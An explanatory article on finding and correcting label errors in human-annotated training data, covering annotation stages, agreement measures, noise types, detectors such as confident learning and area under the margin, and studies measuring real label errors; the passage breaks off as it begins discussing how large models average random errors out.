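# Finding and correcting mistakes in large sets of human-labelled training examples

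## Human labels, label errors and outliers

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to label new examples from examples that people have already labelled. These people are called annotators, and the examples they label form a training set. Spam filters and programs that read medical scans learn this way, and human judgments also shape chatbots' answers. A large training set is likely to contain many labels that are wrong or open to dispute, because annotators make mistakes, instructions don't cover every case, and some examples have no single right answer. Researchers have developed ways to find such labels and ways to train a model despite them. How well these methods work depends on the kinds of mistakes in the training set.

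Suppose the owners of a website want a program to screen its comments. They collect 1,000 comments and show each one to three annotators, who mark it acceptable or unacceptable. The written rule is that a comment is unacceptable if it insults or threatens another person.

### How a training set is made and used

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) describes four stages in making a labelled dataset, drawing on 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. In the first stage, task design, the dataset's owners choose the comments, write the labelling rule and decide whether annotators see each comment alone or with the surrounding conversation. They then recruit and train annotators and collect the labels. Next they assess quality, usually by reading a sample, measuring how often annotators agree, or comparing the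 labels with an expert's. In the last stage, they replace or discard poor labels and settle on a final label for each comment.

Three annotators choosing between two labels always produce a majority, so the owners can reduce 3,000 judgments to 1,000 labels by majority vote. This hides any dissent, which a soft label keeps by recording a distribution over labels, such as 67% unacceptable and 33% acceptable where two of the three annotators objected. The owners may also pay for a trusted set, a small set of examples whose labels someone has checked by a more reliable method than ordinary annotation. For instance, a senior moderator might reread 50 of the comments with the full conversations open. Those 50 need to resemble the rest, because two researchers who spoke to Harvey and colleagues warned that expert labels on an unrepresentative sample will systematically miss problems.

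The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given a comment, it outputs a probability that the comment is unacceptable. The training procedure then computes a penalty, commonly −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. If the recorded label is "unacceptable", the penalty is 0.11 when the model gave that label a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 when it gave it 0.1. The procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, then goes through the set again, often many times.

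That formula does not depend on whether the recorded label is right. Gala's lecture slides, *Imperfect and uncertain labels in computer vision*, likewise note that ordinary training treats every label as fully correct and as the only valid answer. A wrong label can even affect training more than a right one, because a model that correctly classifies a comment as acceptable incurs the large penalty when the comment is recorded as unacceptable.

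Developers of language models often ask annotators to compare responses rather than assign categories. A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a label showing which one the annotator preferred. A reward model learns from many preference pairs to score responses, and developers use its scores to train the language model.

### Label errors and outliers

An example's observed label is the one recorded in the data set, right or wrong. Its true label is the one it should have by some standard other than the record, if such a standard exists. For the comments, that standard is the written rule as a careful reader would apply it after seeing the whole conversation. A label error is an observed label that differs from the true label.

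*A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025) denotes a label error by ỹ ≠ y, where ỹ is the observed label and y is the true but unknown one. Since y is not recorded for the whole set, no one can find the errors by comparing it with ỹ. Some errors are still obvious, such as Harvey and colleagues' example of a photograph of a tree labelled "strawberry", which is wrong whatever species the tree is.

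An outlier is an example whose observed label is improbable given the other labels or a model trained on them. A correctly labelled example can be an outlier, and a mislabelled one can fit the pattern of the other labels, as two of the 1,000 comments show.

In a set of 1,000 comments labelled acceptable or unacceptable, one reads, "You idiot, I laughed so hard I missed my stop. Same time Thursday?" All three annotators recognize that the writer is teasing a friend and correctly mark the comment acceptable. The comment is still an outlier, because nearly every other comment in the set that contains "you idiot" is unacceptable. A model trained on the other 999 comments gives this one only a 4% probability of being acceptable.

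The other comment reads: "Another brilliant contribution from our resident professor." It is a reply mocking a user who misspelt a word, so it is unacceptable under the rule. The annotators saw it without the conversation, took it for praise and marked it acceptable. Most comments that sound like praise have the same label, and the model gives "acceptable" a probability of 97%. The comment has a label error but is not an outlier.

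A search for improbable labels would flag the teasing comment and miss the mockery. If a reviewer trusted the model and changed the teasing comment's label, the set would contain two errors instead of one. The result also depends on the model, since one that weighs single words will give the teasing comment's label a lower probability than one that uses the whole sentence.

### Where bad labels come from

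Some bad labels are slips, where the annotator knows the answer but clicks the wrong button. Others come from misread instructions, as when an annotator marks every comment he disagrees with as unacceptable.

Fatigue is another cause of label errors. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators labelled texts in successive batches, and the average run of identical consecutive labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth or seventh. Runs of five or more became more common in the batches where agreement fell most steeply. This is consistent with annotators no longer deliberating, though the trend was weak for one of the three.

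Guidelines can be too long or too vague. In the interviews for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), one expert said that annotators should not have to read 140 pages to understand the rules. Another recalled guidelines that never strictly defined which pedestrians were "relevant", so annotators interpreted the word differently. Labels can also depend on how the question is asked. Gala notes that annotators for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, gave significantly different answers when picking out the images of a given class than when choosing a class for a given image.

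Annotators may also lack knowledge that the task requires, such as the meaning of an insult in unfamiliar slang. They may all share a mistaken assumption, for example that a politely worded comment cannot be an insult. Several researchers interviewed by Harvey and colleagues described a related shortcut, in which annotators judge a text's sentiment from keywords without reading it carefully.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, fit most of these causes into one equation:

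*Y*ᵢⱼₜ = *μ*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ + *ρ*ᵢ + *σ*ᵢⱼₜ

*Y* is the label annotator *i* reports for example *j* on occasion *t*, and *μ* is the truth about the example. The other three terms make up the error: *β* is the difficulty of the example, *ρ* is a lasting tendency of the annotator, and *σ* is a momentary lapse. Since "acceptable" is not a number, Chew and colleagues apply the sum to an underlying propensity to give the correct label, then use another function to convert that propensity into a probability. Repeated labelling helps to separate the terms. Most annotators mislabel a difficult comment, a lasting tendency affects one annotator's labels across many comments, and a lapse usually disappears when the same annotator labels the comment again.

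How to fix a labelling problem depends on its cause. Retraining annotators, for example, does not fix a vague rule. Harvey and colleagues use the word "error" only for an annotator's failure to follow instructions. They distinguish this from instructions that do not settle the answer, data that do not contain the answer, questions whose answers depend on the annotator's values, and the wrong kind of annotator for the task, such as an AI system in a survey of human preferences. They cite research on managers who treated all labels with low agreement as errors and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, when disagreement on that scale more probably came from unclear instructions or unanswerable items.

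### Rater effects

Psychometricians, who study educational and psychological tests, have long studied rater effects, the scoring habits that an annotator carries from one example to the next. A severe annotator gives lower scores than others do for work of the same quality, and a lenient one gives higher scores. An annotator with a central tendency avoids the ends of the scale, while one with an extreme tendency favours them. With a halo effect, a good impression on one criterion raises the scores on others. In the comment example, a severe annotator is more likely than the other two to mark a borderline remark unacceptable. Central tendency cannot appear with only two labels, but it could if the owners asked for a score from 1 to 7.

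Annotators' scoring habits can change the result of a comparison. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, analysed 6,312 ratings that 15 annotators had given to news summaries from 19 sources, most of them language models. In their statistical model, the log odds that a summary receives one score rather than the score just below it equal the quality of the summary, minus the strictness of the criterion, minus the severity of the annotator, minus a threshold for how that annotator uses that step of the scale. T5 had the highest raw average among the language models. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. The annotators who rated one of these two models scored severely and kept to the middle of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the analysis a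 proof of concept, and many of the summaries had ratings from only one annotator.

### Random and patterned errors

Two training sets with the same number of errors can pose very different problems for a learner. Researchers call label errors "label noise" and distinguish three kinds. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 comments are truly acceptable and 200 are not, that 60 of those 200 are sarcastic insults, and that 50 comments have the wrong observed label.

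- Uniform noise: every label has the same chance of being wrong, here 5%. About 40 errors fall on acceptable comments and 10 on unacceptable ones.
- Class-dependent noise: the chance of an error depends on the true label. Annotators who are reluctant to condemn might pass 40 of the 200 unacceptable comments (20%) and wrongly condemn 10 of the 800 acceptable ones (1.25%).
- Feature-dependent noise: the chance of an error also depends on the content of the example. Annotators might pass 50 of the 60 sarcastic insults and label everything else correctly.

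The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses the names symmetric, asymmetric and instance-dependent noise for the same three kinds. With *c* > 2 classes, uniform noise spreads the errors evenly, so if a label is wrong with probability τ, each wrong class has probability τ/(*c* − 1).

A random error can't be predicted from the content of the example. Mis-clicks are random errors, and uniform noise is the mathematical model of them. A patterned error depends on features of the example, so a model can learn to predict and repeat it. For example, a model learns from the 50 sarcastic insults that sarcasm is acceptable. Class-dependent noise is in between, because a model can learn that errors are more common among unacceptable comments but not which of those comments are mislabelled.

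A shared error is a patterned error that most annotators make in the same way, so majority voting does not correct it. If three annotators each mislabel 10% of the comments independently, at least two of them will be wrong about the same comment only 2.8% of the time. But if all three read the same sarcastic insults as praise, the majority label will be wrong for every one of those comments.

According to *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (2023), most studies of noise in text classification inject errors at random. This is easy, but it may make models look more robust to noise than they are. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) showed experimentally that feature-dependent noise can lower a model's accuracy at much smaller amounts than noise that doesn't depend on features. Accuracy fell most when the wrong labels created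 a false boundary between classes, far from the real one.

### What agreement measures

Most annotation teams judge their labels by how often annotators agree. Raw agreement is too generous a measure, since two people who label at random will still agree on some comments. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement to expect by chance. Suppose that two annotators label the same 100 comments and agree on 80, so that *p*ₒ is 0.80. Each of them marks half the comments unacceptable, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to read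 in terms of disagreement. These two annotators disagree on 20% of the comments where chance would produce 50%, which is 0.4 times as much, and 0.4 is 1 minus kappa.

The correction matters most when one label is rare. If each annotator marks only 10 of the 100 comments unacceptable, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Agreement on 80 comments then gives a kappa of about −0.11, and the two annotators never agree that a comment is unacceptable. With three or more annotators, the most common approach is to average over all pairs.

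High agreement does not prove that labels are correct, because agreement is calculated without the true labels. If both annotators mistake every sarcastic insult for praise, each of those comments counts as an agreement. Harvey and colleagues use measurement theory to distinguish reliability, which is whether a measurement repeats, from validity, which is whether it is right. Trying to increase reliability can reduce validity. A researcher they interviewed had labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, and her team chose longer passages as the unit to label in order to raise agreement. A stereotype that appeared three times in a passage then counted only once, although repetition was part of what made it harmful.

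Low agreement between annotators does not prove that their labels are wrong, since they may differ in their values. Having the same annotator label an example again some weeks later can help distinguish a careless mistake from a settled opinion, but few teams do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a computational linguistics archive reported such a check.

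### Four views on unusual labels

Researchers disagree about what to do with labels that look wrong. Some hold that software can find most wrong labels so that people can correct or remove them before training. Others expect a model trained on enough examples to average out the errors, which would make much of this repair unnecessary. Those who study human label variation (disagreement where more than one label is defensible) would keep unusual labels as a record of real differences in judgment. Sceptics distrust any check that uses only the labels, because an error that most annotators share looks the same as a correct label.

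## The view that wrong labels can be found and repaired

Cleaning a training set means removing, relabelling or giving less weight to examples whose labels are probably wrong. The case for it starts from the overlap between examples. If 40 comments contain the same insult and annotators marked 38 of them unacceptable, the other two are worth checking, even though nobody has recorded the true labels. A model can make this comparison across thousands of words and phrases at once.

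Such a search helps human checkers find errors much faster. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 comments have wrong labels and that a senior moderator has time to reread 50 comments. If she picks them at random, she can expect to find two or three errors. If a detector picks them and is right 70% of the time, she will find 35. The repair also lasts, because the owners can train any later model on the corrected set. They can also correct the test set, the labelled examples that developers hold back to measure a finished model's accuracy. A wrong label there can make a correct answer count as a mistake, and more training data cannot fix that.

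Researchers test detectors by planting errors in a dataset and counting how many the detector finds, by asking people to check the labels it flags, or by comparing models trained on the data before and after cleaning. A detector that does well on planted errors may still do little to improve the final model.

### Several labels for each example

When several annotators label the same comment, the owners can improve on a majority vote if they know how reliable each annotator is. Suppose three annotators must say whether a comment contains an insult. One who is right 90% of the time answers yes, and two who are right 60% of the time answer no. If the comment does contain an insult, the probability of these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it does not, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. Assuming that both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the probability of yes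 is

0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8

so the better answer is yes, against the majority. It would take six annotators of accuracy 0.6 to outweigh the one of accuracy 0.9.

Owners rarely know these accuracies in advance. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate them from the labels themselves. Their method alternates between estimating the true labels from the annotators' accuracies, as in the calculation above, and estimating each annotator's accuracy by comparing that person's answers with the estimated labels.

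For example, annotators A, B and C each label the same ten comments. All three agree on six comments, A and B outvote C on three, and B and C outvote A on one. The procedure can start by treating vote shares as probabilities, so that a two-to-one majority has a 67% chance of being right. This gives estimated accuracies of about 83% for A, 87% for B and 77% for C. When the label probabilities are recalculated from these accuracies, the majority is 91% likely to be right where A and B outvoted C, but only 81% likely where B and C outvoted A. With the new probabilities, B's estimated accuracy rises to 95% and C's falls to 70%. The procedure repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

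Dawid and Skene's full model replaces the single accuracy with a table for each annotator, which holds the probability of every answer given every true label. A severe annotator might mark 98% of unacceptable comments correctly but only 80% of acceptable ones, and the table records both figures. The model also estimates how common each true label is, in place of the equal odds assumed above. In symbols, the probability that comment *i* has the true label *j* is proportional to

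*p*ⱼ × ∏ₖ *π*ₖ(*l*ᵢₖ | *j*)

where *p*ⱼ is the share of comments whose true label is *j*, *l*ᵢₖ is the label that annotator *k* gave to comment *i*, and *π*ₖ is that annotator's table. Multiplying the annotators' probabilities in this way is valid only if they make their mistakes independently of one another.

### One label for each example

Many sets have only one label per example, so a model has to provide a second label for comparison. That model must not be trained on the label being checked, because a large neural network can memorize its whole training set, wrong labels included. In *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (1999), Carla Brodley and Mark Friedl avoided this problem by using cross-validation, a standard way to test models, as a filter. The owners of the 1,000 comments could divide them into five groups of 200, train a model on four of the groups and use it to label the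 fifth. After five rounds, with a different group held out each time, every comment has a predicted label from a model that was not trained on its observed label.

Brodley and Friedl trained several kinds of model in each round and compared two rules for discarding examples. A majority filter discards an example if most of the models disagree with its observed label, and a consensus filter discards it only if all of them do. The majority filter catches more errors but also throws away more good examples, so they recommended it for large sets and the consensus filter for small ones.

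Both filters use only the label a model predicts, which works poorly when the model is more confident about one class than another, or when one class is rare. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) addresses this by setting a separate confidence threshold for each class. The method, available as the software package cleanlab, became a common baseline for later detectors.

### Confident learning step by step

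The method needs only the observed labels and a table of probabilities from cross-validation. Suppose annotators have labelled ten photographs of cats and dogs, five as "cat" and five as "dog". The model gives those labelled "cat" a probability of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.30 of being cats. It gives those labelled "dog" a probability of 0.80, 0.70, 0.65, 0.45 and 0.10 of being dogs.

The first step sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability that the model gives to that class among the examples with that label. The threshold is 0.78 for cats and 0.54 for dogs, because this model predicts dogs with lower confidence.

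The second step counts each photograph under the class whose threshold its probability reaches. If it reaches more than one threshold, it counts under the class with the highest probability. The last photograph labelled "cat" has a dog probability of 0.70, which is above the dog threshold of 0.54, so it counts as a dog labelled "cat". The last one labelled "dog" has a cat probability of 0.90, so it counts as a cat labelled "dog". The fourth photograph labelled "dog" has a cat probability of 0.55 and a dog probability of 0.45. It reaches neither threshold, so it is not counted, although a filter that used only the most probable class would have flagged it.

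| Observed label | Counted as cat | Counted as dog | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The third step turns the counts into a joint distribution, which estimates how often each observed label occurs together with each true label. The procedure scales each row to match the number of photographs with that observed label, then divides by the total:

*Q*ᵢⱼ = (*C*ᵢⱼ / Σⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ) × *n*ᵢ / *n*

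Here *C*ᵢⱼ is the number of examples labelled *i* and counted as *j*, *n*ᵢ is the number labelled *i*, and *n* is the size of the set. The "cat" row becomes 0.40 and 0.10, and the "dog" row becomes 0.125 and 0.375. The two cells where *i* and *j* differ add up to an estimated error rate of 22.5%. Annotators labelled an estimated 24% of the true cats "dog" (0.125 out of 0.525) and 21% of the true dogs "cat".

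By default, the last step removes the examples in the off-diagonal cells of the count matrix, here one photograph from each row. Alternatively, it can use the joint distribution to decide how many examples to remove, then rank the examples to choose which ones. One version removes the examples in each class with the lowest probability for their own label. Another goes through each pair of classes and removes the examples whose probability for the other class most exceeds the probability for their own. A cautious user can remove only the examples that both versions select. The final model then trains on the remaining examples, with extra weight on classes that lost many.

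Northcutt and colleagues prove that the default version finds every error and flags nothing else if certain conditions hold. Every example must have a true label, and the chance of an error must depend only on that label, as in the comment example's class-dependent noise. A photograph of a cat must be more likely than a photograph of a dog to receive the label "cat", and the same must hold for every other class. The model's probabilities may be wrong for every photograph, but each must fall on the same side of its threshold as the ideal probability. If the threshold for dogs is 0.8 and the ideal probability is 0.9, the model may give 0.81 but not 0.79. No example may reach two thresholds at once.

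The second condition is often false for human labels, because it implies that annotators are as likely to mislabel a sharp photograph of a cat as a blurred one. The 50 sarcastic insults in the comment example do not meet the condition at all.

Even when nobody removes any examples, the joint distribution can expose a badly designed set of labels. In ImageNet, the method estimated that 645 images of missiles were labelled "projectile", their parent class. It also showed that ImageNet had two classes for the same garment, the maillot.

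### Signals from training and from pretrained models

Other detectors watch a model while it trains. A network usually learns broad patterns before it memorizes exceptions, so a wrong label tends to be improbable for much of the training even if the model ends up reproducing it. The area under the margin, which Geoff Pleiss and colleagues introduced in 2020, measures this. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, write it as

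AUM(*x*, *y*) = (1/*T*) Σₜ [ *f*ₜ(*x*)ᵧ − max_{*c* ≠ *y*} *f*ₜ(*x*)_*c* ]

where *f*ₜ(*x*)ᵧ is the model's confidence in the observed label *y* at checkpoint *t*, and the second term is its confidence in the strongest rival. Suppose a photograph of a dog has the label "cat", and its margins at four checkpoints are −0.6, −0.4, −0.1 and 0.5. A correctly labelled cat has margins of 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. At the last checkpoint the model gives both photographs their observed label. The averages still separate them, at −0.15 for the dog and 0.63 for the cat.

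Dataset cartography, which Swabha Swayamdipta and colleagues also introduced in 2020, uses the same training history to map the examples. One axis is the average probability the model assigns to the observed label during training, and the other is how much that probability varies. Examples with high, steady probabilities are easy to learn, and those with strongly varying probabilities are ambiguous. Label errors are most likely among examples whose probabilities stay low throughout, but this group also includes unusual examples that are labelled correctly.

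Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, used a simpler method for text. They took a language model already trained on a large body of unlabelled text and trained it further on the labelled task. They then used it to sort examples it had not seen by −ln *p*, highest first, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the existing label. This is the same penalty that training uses. People check the list from the top for as long as the budget lasts.

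The benefit comes from the model's prior knowledge of language. Among 13 pretrained models, those that scored higher on a general test of language understanding were also better at finding label errors (*r*² = 0.79). Adding confident learning made almost no difference. On IMDB film reviews, the versions with and without it flagged nearly the same 316 reviews, and human checkers confirmed 276 errors for each.

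Developers can also have a general-purpose language model check the labels without training it on the set. They give the model the labelling rule, the comment and the surrounding conversation, ask it for a label, and send any disagreement to a person. Since the model has never seen the observed labels, it cannot have memorized them, and the conversation may reveal mockery that the annotators had no chance to notice. But the model may misread the rule or share the annotators' assumptions, so the owners need a trusted set to measure how often it is right when it disagrees with a label.

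### Finding planted errors

Most comparisons of detectors count how many deliberately planted errors each one finds, because this needs no human checking. The two usual measures are precision, the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and recall, the share of wrong labels that the detector flags. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high.

Goswami, Sanil and colleagues tested four detectors on images, text, tables and time series in *AQuA*, a 2023 benchmark. They planted errors of several kinds in 2%, 10% or 40% of the labels. Two of the detectors were confident learning and the area under the margin. A third, SimiFeat, compares each label with those of the most similar examples and needs no trained classifier. The fourth, CINCER, refers suspicious examples to a human expert, along with training examples that conflict with them. SimiFeat ranked first at finding the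 planted errors, with CINCER close behind, and confident learning ranked last. All four did worse when the errors depended on the class or content of the example than when they were uniform.

Goswami and colleagues compute F1 separately for wrong and right labels and weight the two by how common each is. Right labels are the majority at every noise rate, so a detector that flagged nothing would score 97 out of 100 when 2% of labels are wrong, 85 at 10% and 45 at 40%. The average, 75.8, is a baseline for judging these scores. Under uniform noise, the area under the margin method scored between 73.3 and 76.0 on all 16 datasets in the results, which suggests that it flagged very little. SimiFeat scored 76.7 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, which is barely above the baseline. CINCER clearly succeeded on handwritten digits, with a score of 89.0. Confident learning scored 23.1 on the same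 digits, so far below the baseline that it must have flagged many correct labels.

In a more recent test, confident learning had the opposite fault of missing too many errors. Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, randomly mislabelled 5% of the images in four medical sets. On chest X-rays, with one of the two networks they tried, confident learning found only 42% of the errors, though 94% of its flags were correct. Their method, ALED, found 85% of the errors, and 84% of its flags were correct.

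ALED ignores the network's final output, on the grounds that the last layer is the likeliest to have memorized wrong labels. It takes the numbers that the network computes just before that layer and reduces them to a few dimensions. Then it fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class, using an estimator that outliers hardly affect. For each image it calculates

Λ = *f*(image | other label) / *f*(image | observed label)

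and flags the image if Λ is above 2. In its present form ALED compares only two classes at a time. Its advantage shrinks when the network has not already trained on a large image collection. With 546 training images of breast tissue, it found less than 8% of the errors, and confident learning found none.

A detector's precision also depends on how many errors there are to find. In *Reliable Mislabel Detection for Video Capsule Endoscopy Data*, Werner, Oexle and colleagues (2026) worked with images from a camera that patients swallow. Their system trains a network three times and averages the loss for each frame. It then fits three overlapping bell curves to the losses, one each for correctly labelled, difficult and mislabelled frames. When the researchers flipped 1% of the labels in a set of 47,238 frames, the system found 456 of the 471 errors but also discarded 916 correctly labelled frames.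 When they flipped 10%, it found 4,355 of 4,722 errors and discarded 991 correctly labelled frames. The number of false alarms hardly changed, so about a third of the flags were right in the first case and about four fifths in the second. Carefully labelled sets are closer to the first case.

### Finding real errors

Chong and colleagues compared several kinds of noise and found that planted errors are often easier to detect than the ones annotators make. Researchers can instead run a detector on existing labels and ask people to check what it flags. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, did this for ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They used confident learning to select likely errors, which cut the number of examples needing human review by as much as 90%. Five annotators on Mechanical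 Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, then reviewed each selected example. It counted as an error if fewer than three of them supported the existing label.

Annotators confirmed that 51% of the flagged labels were wrong, on average, and at least an estimated 3.3% of all labels in the ten sets were wrong. The figure is a minimum because nobody checked the labels that confident learning had not flagged. Error rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.1% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches. In the ImageNet validation set, annotators confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 images. The share of flagged labels confirmed as wrong also varied, from 15 of 100 in MNIST to 275 of 307 in the audio set. Some false alarms were correct labels on unusual pictures, such as an aeroplane seen from the pilot's seat.

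This was the first systematic count of its kind, and it gave the supporters of cleaning their best-known evidence. However, its definition of an error is broad. Of the 725 errors confirmed in the IMDB reviews, only 173 were cases where a majority of the five annotators chose the opposite label. In the other 552, the annotators reached no majority, perhaps because the review was mixed or the annotators were careless.

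Chong and colleagues investigated the second possibility by rechecking the same flagged reviews. In early trials with the original procedure, they had found that some annotators spent unreasonably little time reading and often disagreed with experts and with one another. Annotators in the original study averaged five seconds per review. For the second check, annotators needed a strong record on the site, had to live in one of six English-speaking countries, and had to pass a test of four unambiguous questions. Chong and colleagues also included questions with known answers throughout the work. The target pay was $10 an hour. The new annotators still averaged only about 12 seconds per review, half the time it would take to read one at normal speed.

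Agreement rose sharply. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, went from 0.13 to 0.46 on the IMDB reviews and from 0.01 to 0.56 on a set of Amazon product reviews. The verdicts changed as well:

| Verdict on the flagged reviews | IMDB, first check | IMDB, second check | Amazon, first check | Amazon, second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority for a different label | 173 | 183 | 302 | 357 |
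| No majority for any label | 552 | 358 | 430 | 153 |
| Majority for the observed label | 585 | 769 | 268 | 490 |

The share of flagged reviews that counted as errors fell from 55% to 41% for IMDB and from 73% to 51% for Amazon. Clear errors, where a majority chose a different label, became slightly more common. The drop came from reviews where no label won a majority, so poor checking had caused much of the earlier disagreement. Individual verdicts were less stable than the totals. On Amazon, only 383 of the 1,000 reviews received the same verdict both times, and 117 of the 302 that had seemed clearly mislabelled turned out to have the right label.

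On 100 of the reviews, the first check matched the experts' verdict 52 times and the second 72 times, which suggests that the second check was better but still far from perfect. The experts agreed with each other on only 79% of the items. The share of flagged errors that people confirm depends heavily on who those people are.

The stricter procedure let Chong and colleagues compare detectors fairly. Each method flagged 1,310 IMDB reviews, and annotators confirmed errors in 541 of those chosen by confident learning and 909 of those chosen by a group of three pretrained language models. On Amazon, where each method flagged 1,000 reviews, annotators confirmed 505 and 660 respectively. Chong and colleagues estimate that checking the most suspicious 5% of a test set in this way can uncover up to two thirds of its errors. The estimate assumes that about 5% of the labels are wrong, because nobody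 has relabelled either set in full to measure the actual rate.

Specialist checks of the labels ranked most suspicious have given encouraging results. After their experiment with planted errors, Werner and colleagues ran the same system on Galar, a set of 3.5 million capsule endoscopy frames. Three gastroenterologists reviewed 100 of the 500 most suspicious frames, which came from more than 50 videos. At least two of the three judged the observed label wrong in 78 cases. In 49 of these, the original annotators had marked an abnormal frame as normal. All three specialists were co-authors of the study, and two had helped to create Galar. The system then changed 31,650 labels and discarded 167,709 frames, but its precision among the top 500 is weak evidence of its precision on the rest.

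None of these checks measures how many real errors a detector misses, because people looked only at what it flagged. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) measured this in *From Label Error Detection to Correction* by re-annotating the pedestrians in KITTI, a set of street scenes used in self-driving research. Several annotators searched each image for people, and at least 11 then answered simple questions about each figure, such as whether it was a real human. At least 18% of the pedestrian labels were missing or badly placed. Existing detectors, followed by human review, recovered hundreds of these errors in less time than people would need to draw the boxes by hand, but even the best detectors missed up to 66% of the errors. Finding an unmarked pedestrian is harder than judging an existing label, so this percentage may not apply to ordinary classification. Penquitt and colleagues also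 found that careless review could introduce more errors than it corrected.

### Improving the final model

Owners usually clean a set because they want a better model, and some recent gains have been large. In the endoscopy study, a network trained on the original Galar labels reached an F1 score of 53.7 at spotting abnormalities. Correcting the suspect labels raised the score to 64.2, and discarding further suspect frames raised it to 71.6. The test set was the same each time and kept its original labels. Chaudhry and colleagues mislabelled 10% of their chest X-rays and then removed whatever each detector flagged. Cleaning with ALED reduced the final model's errors by 33.8%, compared with 6.2% for standard confident learning.

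In the AQuA comparison, by contrast, most final models did about as well without any cleaning. On CIFAR-10 with uniform noise, the average F1 score was 63.2 without cleaning and 63.4 after SimiFeat removed the examples it flagged. The detectors had differed clearly in how well they found planted errors, but those differences mostly disappeared in the final models' scores. Confident learning was again the exception, with a score of only 36.9 after cleaning. Cleaning could also do harm when no errors had been added. On recordings of whale calls, the score was 68.2 with the uncleaned labels and no higher than 53 after cleaning with any of the four detectors.

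Such losses occur partly because detectors mistake rare examples for mislabelled ones. A model trained on few examples of a class tends to give that class low probabilities, so even its correct labels look suspicious. Chibane and colleagues illustrate this with a set of text messages, about 10% of which are spam. The five messages that the area under the margin ranked as most suspect were all labelled "spam", and three of those labels were correct. Discarding the five messages would have removed some of the examples most needed to train a spam filter.

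Their remedy is calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities until they match how often it is right, so that labels given a probability of 80% are correct about 80% of the time. They tried it with four detectors on 19 datasets. The detectors discarded examples from rare classes faster than others without calibration, but at the same rate with it. Calibration also significantly improved the final models for all four detectors. A few dozen examples were enough for it to help, and a few hundred gave most of the benefit. Even calibrating on a set that contained errors did not make the results significantly worse than not calibrating.

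The labels in this experiment came from automatic rules, such as one that marks any film review containing "pleasant" as positive, so the errors may differ from those human annotators make. Chibane and colleagues also used a validation set with correct labels to decide how much of the training set to discard, from 10% to 90%, and dataset owners without such a set would have to guess.

Cleaning the examples that developers use to choose between models may matter more than cleaning the training examples. Chong and colleagues trained language models on noisy labels and selected the best settings with either a noisy or a cleaned validation set. Cleaning the validation set raised final accuracy from 90.1% to 95.1% on IMDB reviews with planted errors, and by 2.4 and 3.5 points on two other datasets. On a fourth dataset, it lowered accuracy from 89.3% to 88.5%, although the published table lists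 the drop as a gain.

They also compared noisy with correct training labels while keeping the validation set correct. Errors in the training labels lowered accuracy by less than one point on the first three sets, but by more than 11 points on the fourth. The fourth set consists of tweets, and its wrong labels came from majority votes of real annotators, who disagreed with experts about 20% of the time. Human errors therefore did the most damage in training, and this was also the set where the detector's repairs to the validation labels failed to help.

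Errors in test sets can also mislead developers. When Northcutt and colleagues corrected the wrong labels they had found in ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the ranking of well-known models did not change. But larger models had reproduced more of the systematic label errors, and these answers had been scored as correct. If the share of mislabelled test images in ImageNet rose by 6%, a small network, ResNet-18, would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. Chong and colleagues, however, advise against using a single model to clean a benchmark that many teams share, because the repairs may favour models of the same family.

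## The view that large learners average errors out

Many researchers think that a model can learn the right answers from a training set with many wrong labels if the set is large enough. If the errors are random, they are spread across different wrong answers and tend to cancel out, while the correct labels reinforce the same answer. Dataset owners might then do better to buy more labels than to check the ones they have.

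### How random errors cancel

Suppose a set of labelled pictures of handwritten digits contains 100 labels picked uniformly at random from the ten digits for every correct label. On average, ten of those 100 will be correct by luck. For pictures of a 3, the label "3" makes up 11 of every 101 labels, or 10.9%, and each of the nine wrong digits makes up 10 of every 101, or 9.9%. About 89% of the labels are wrong, but "3" is still the most common label.

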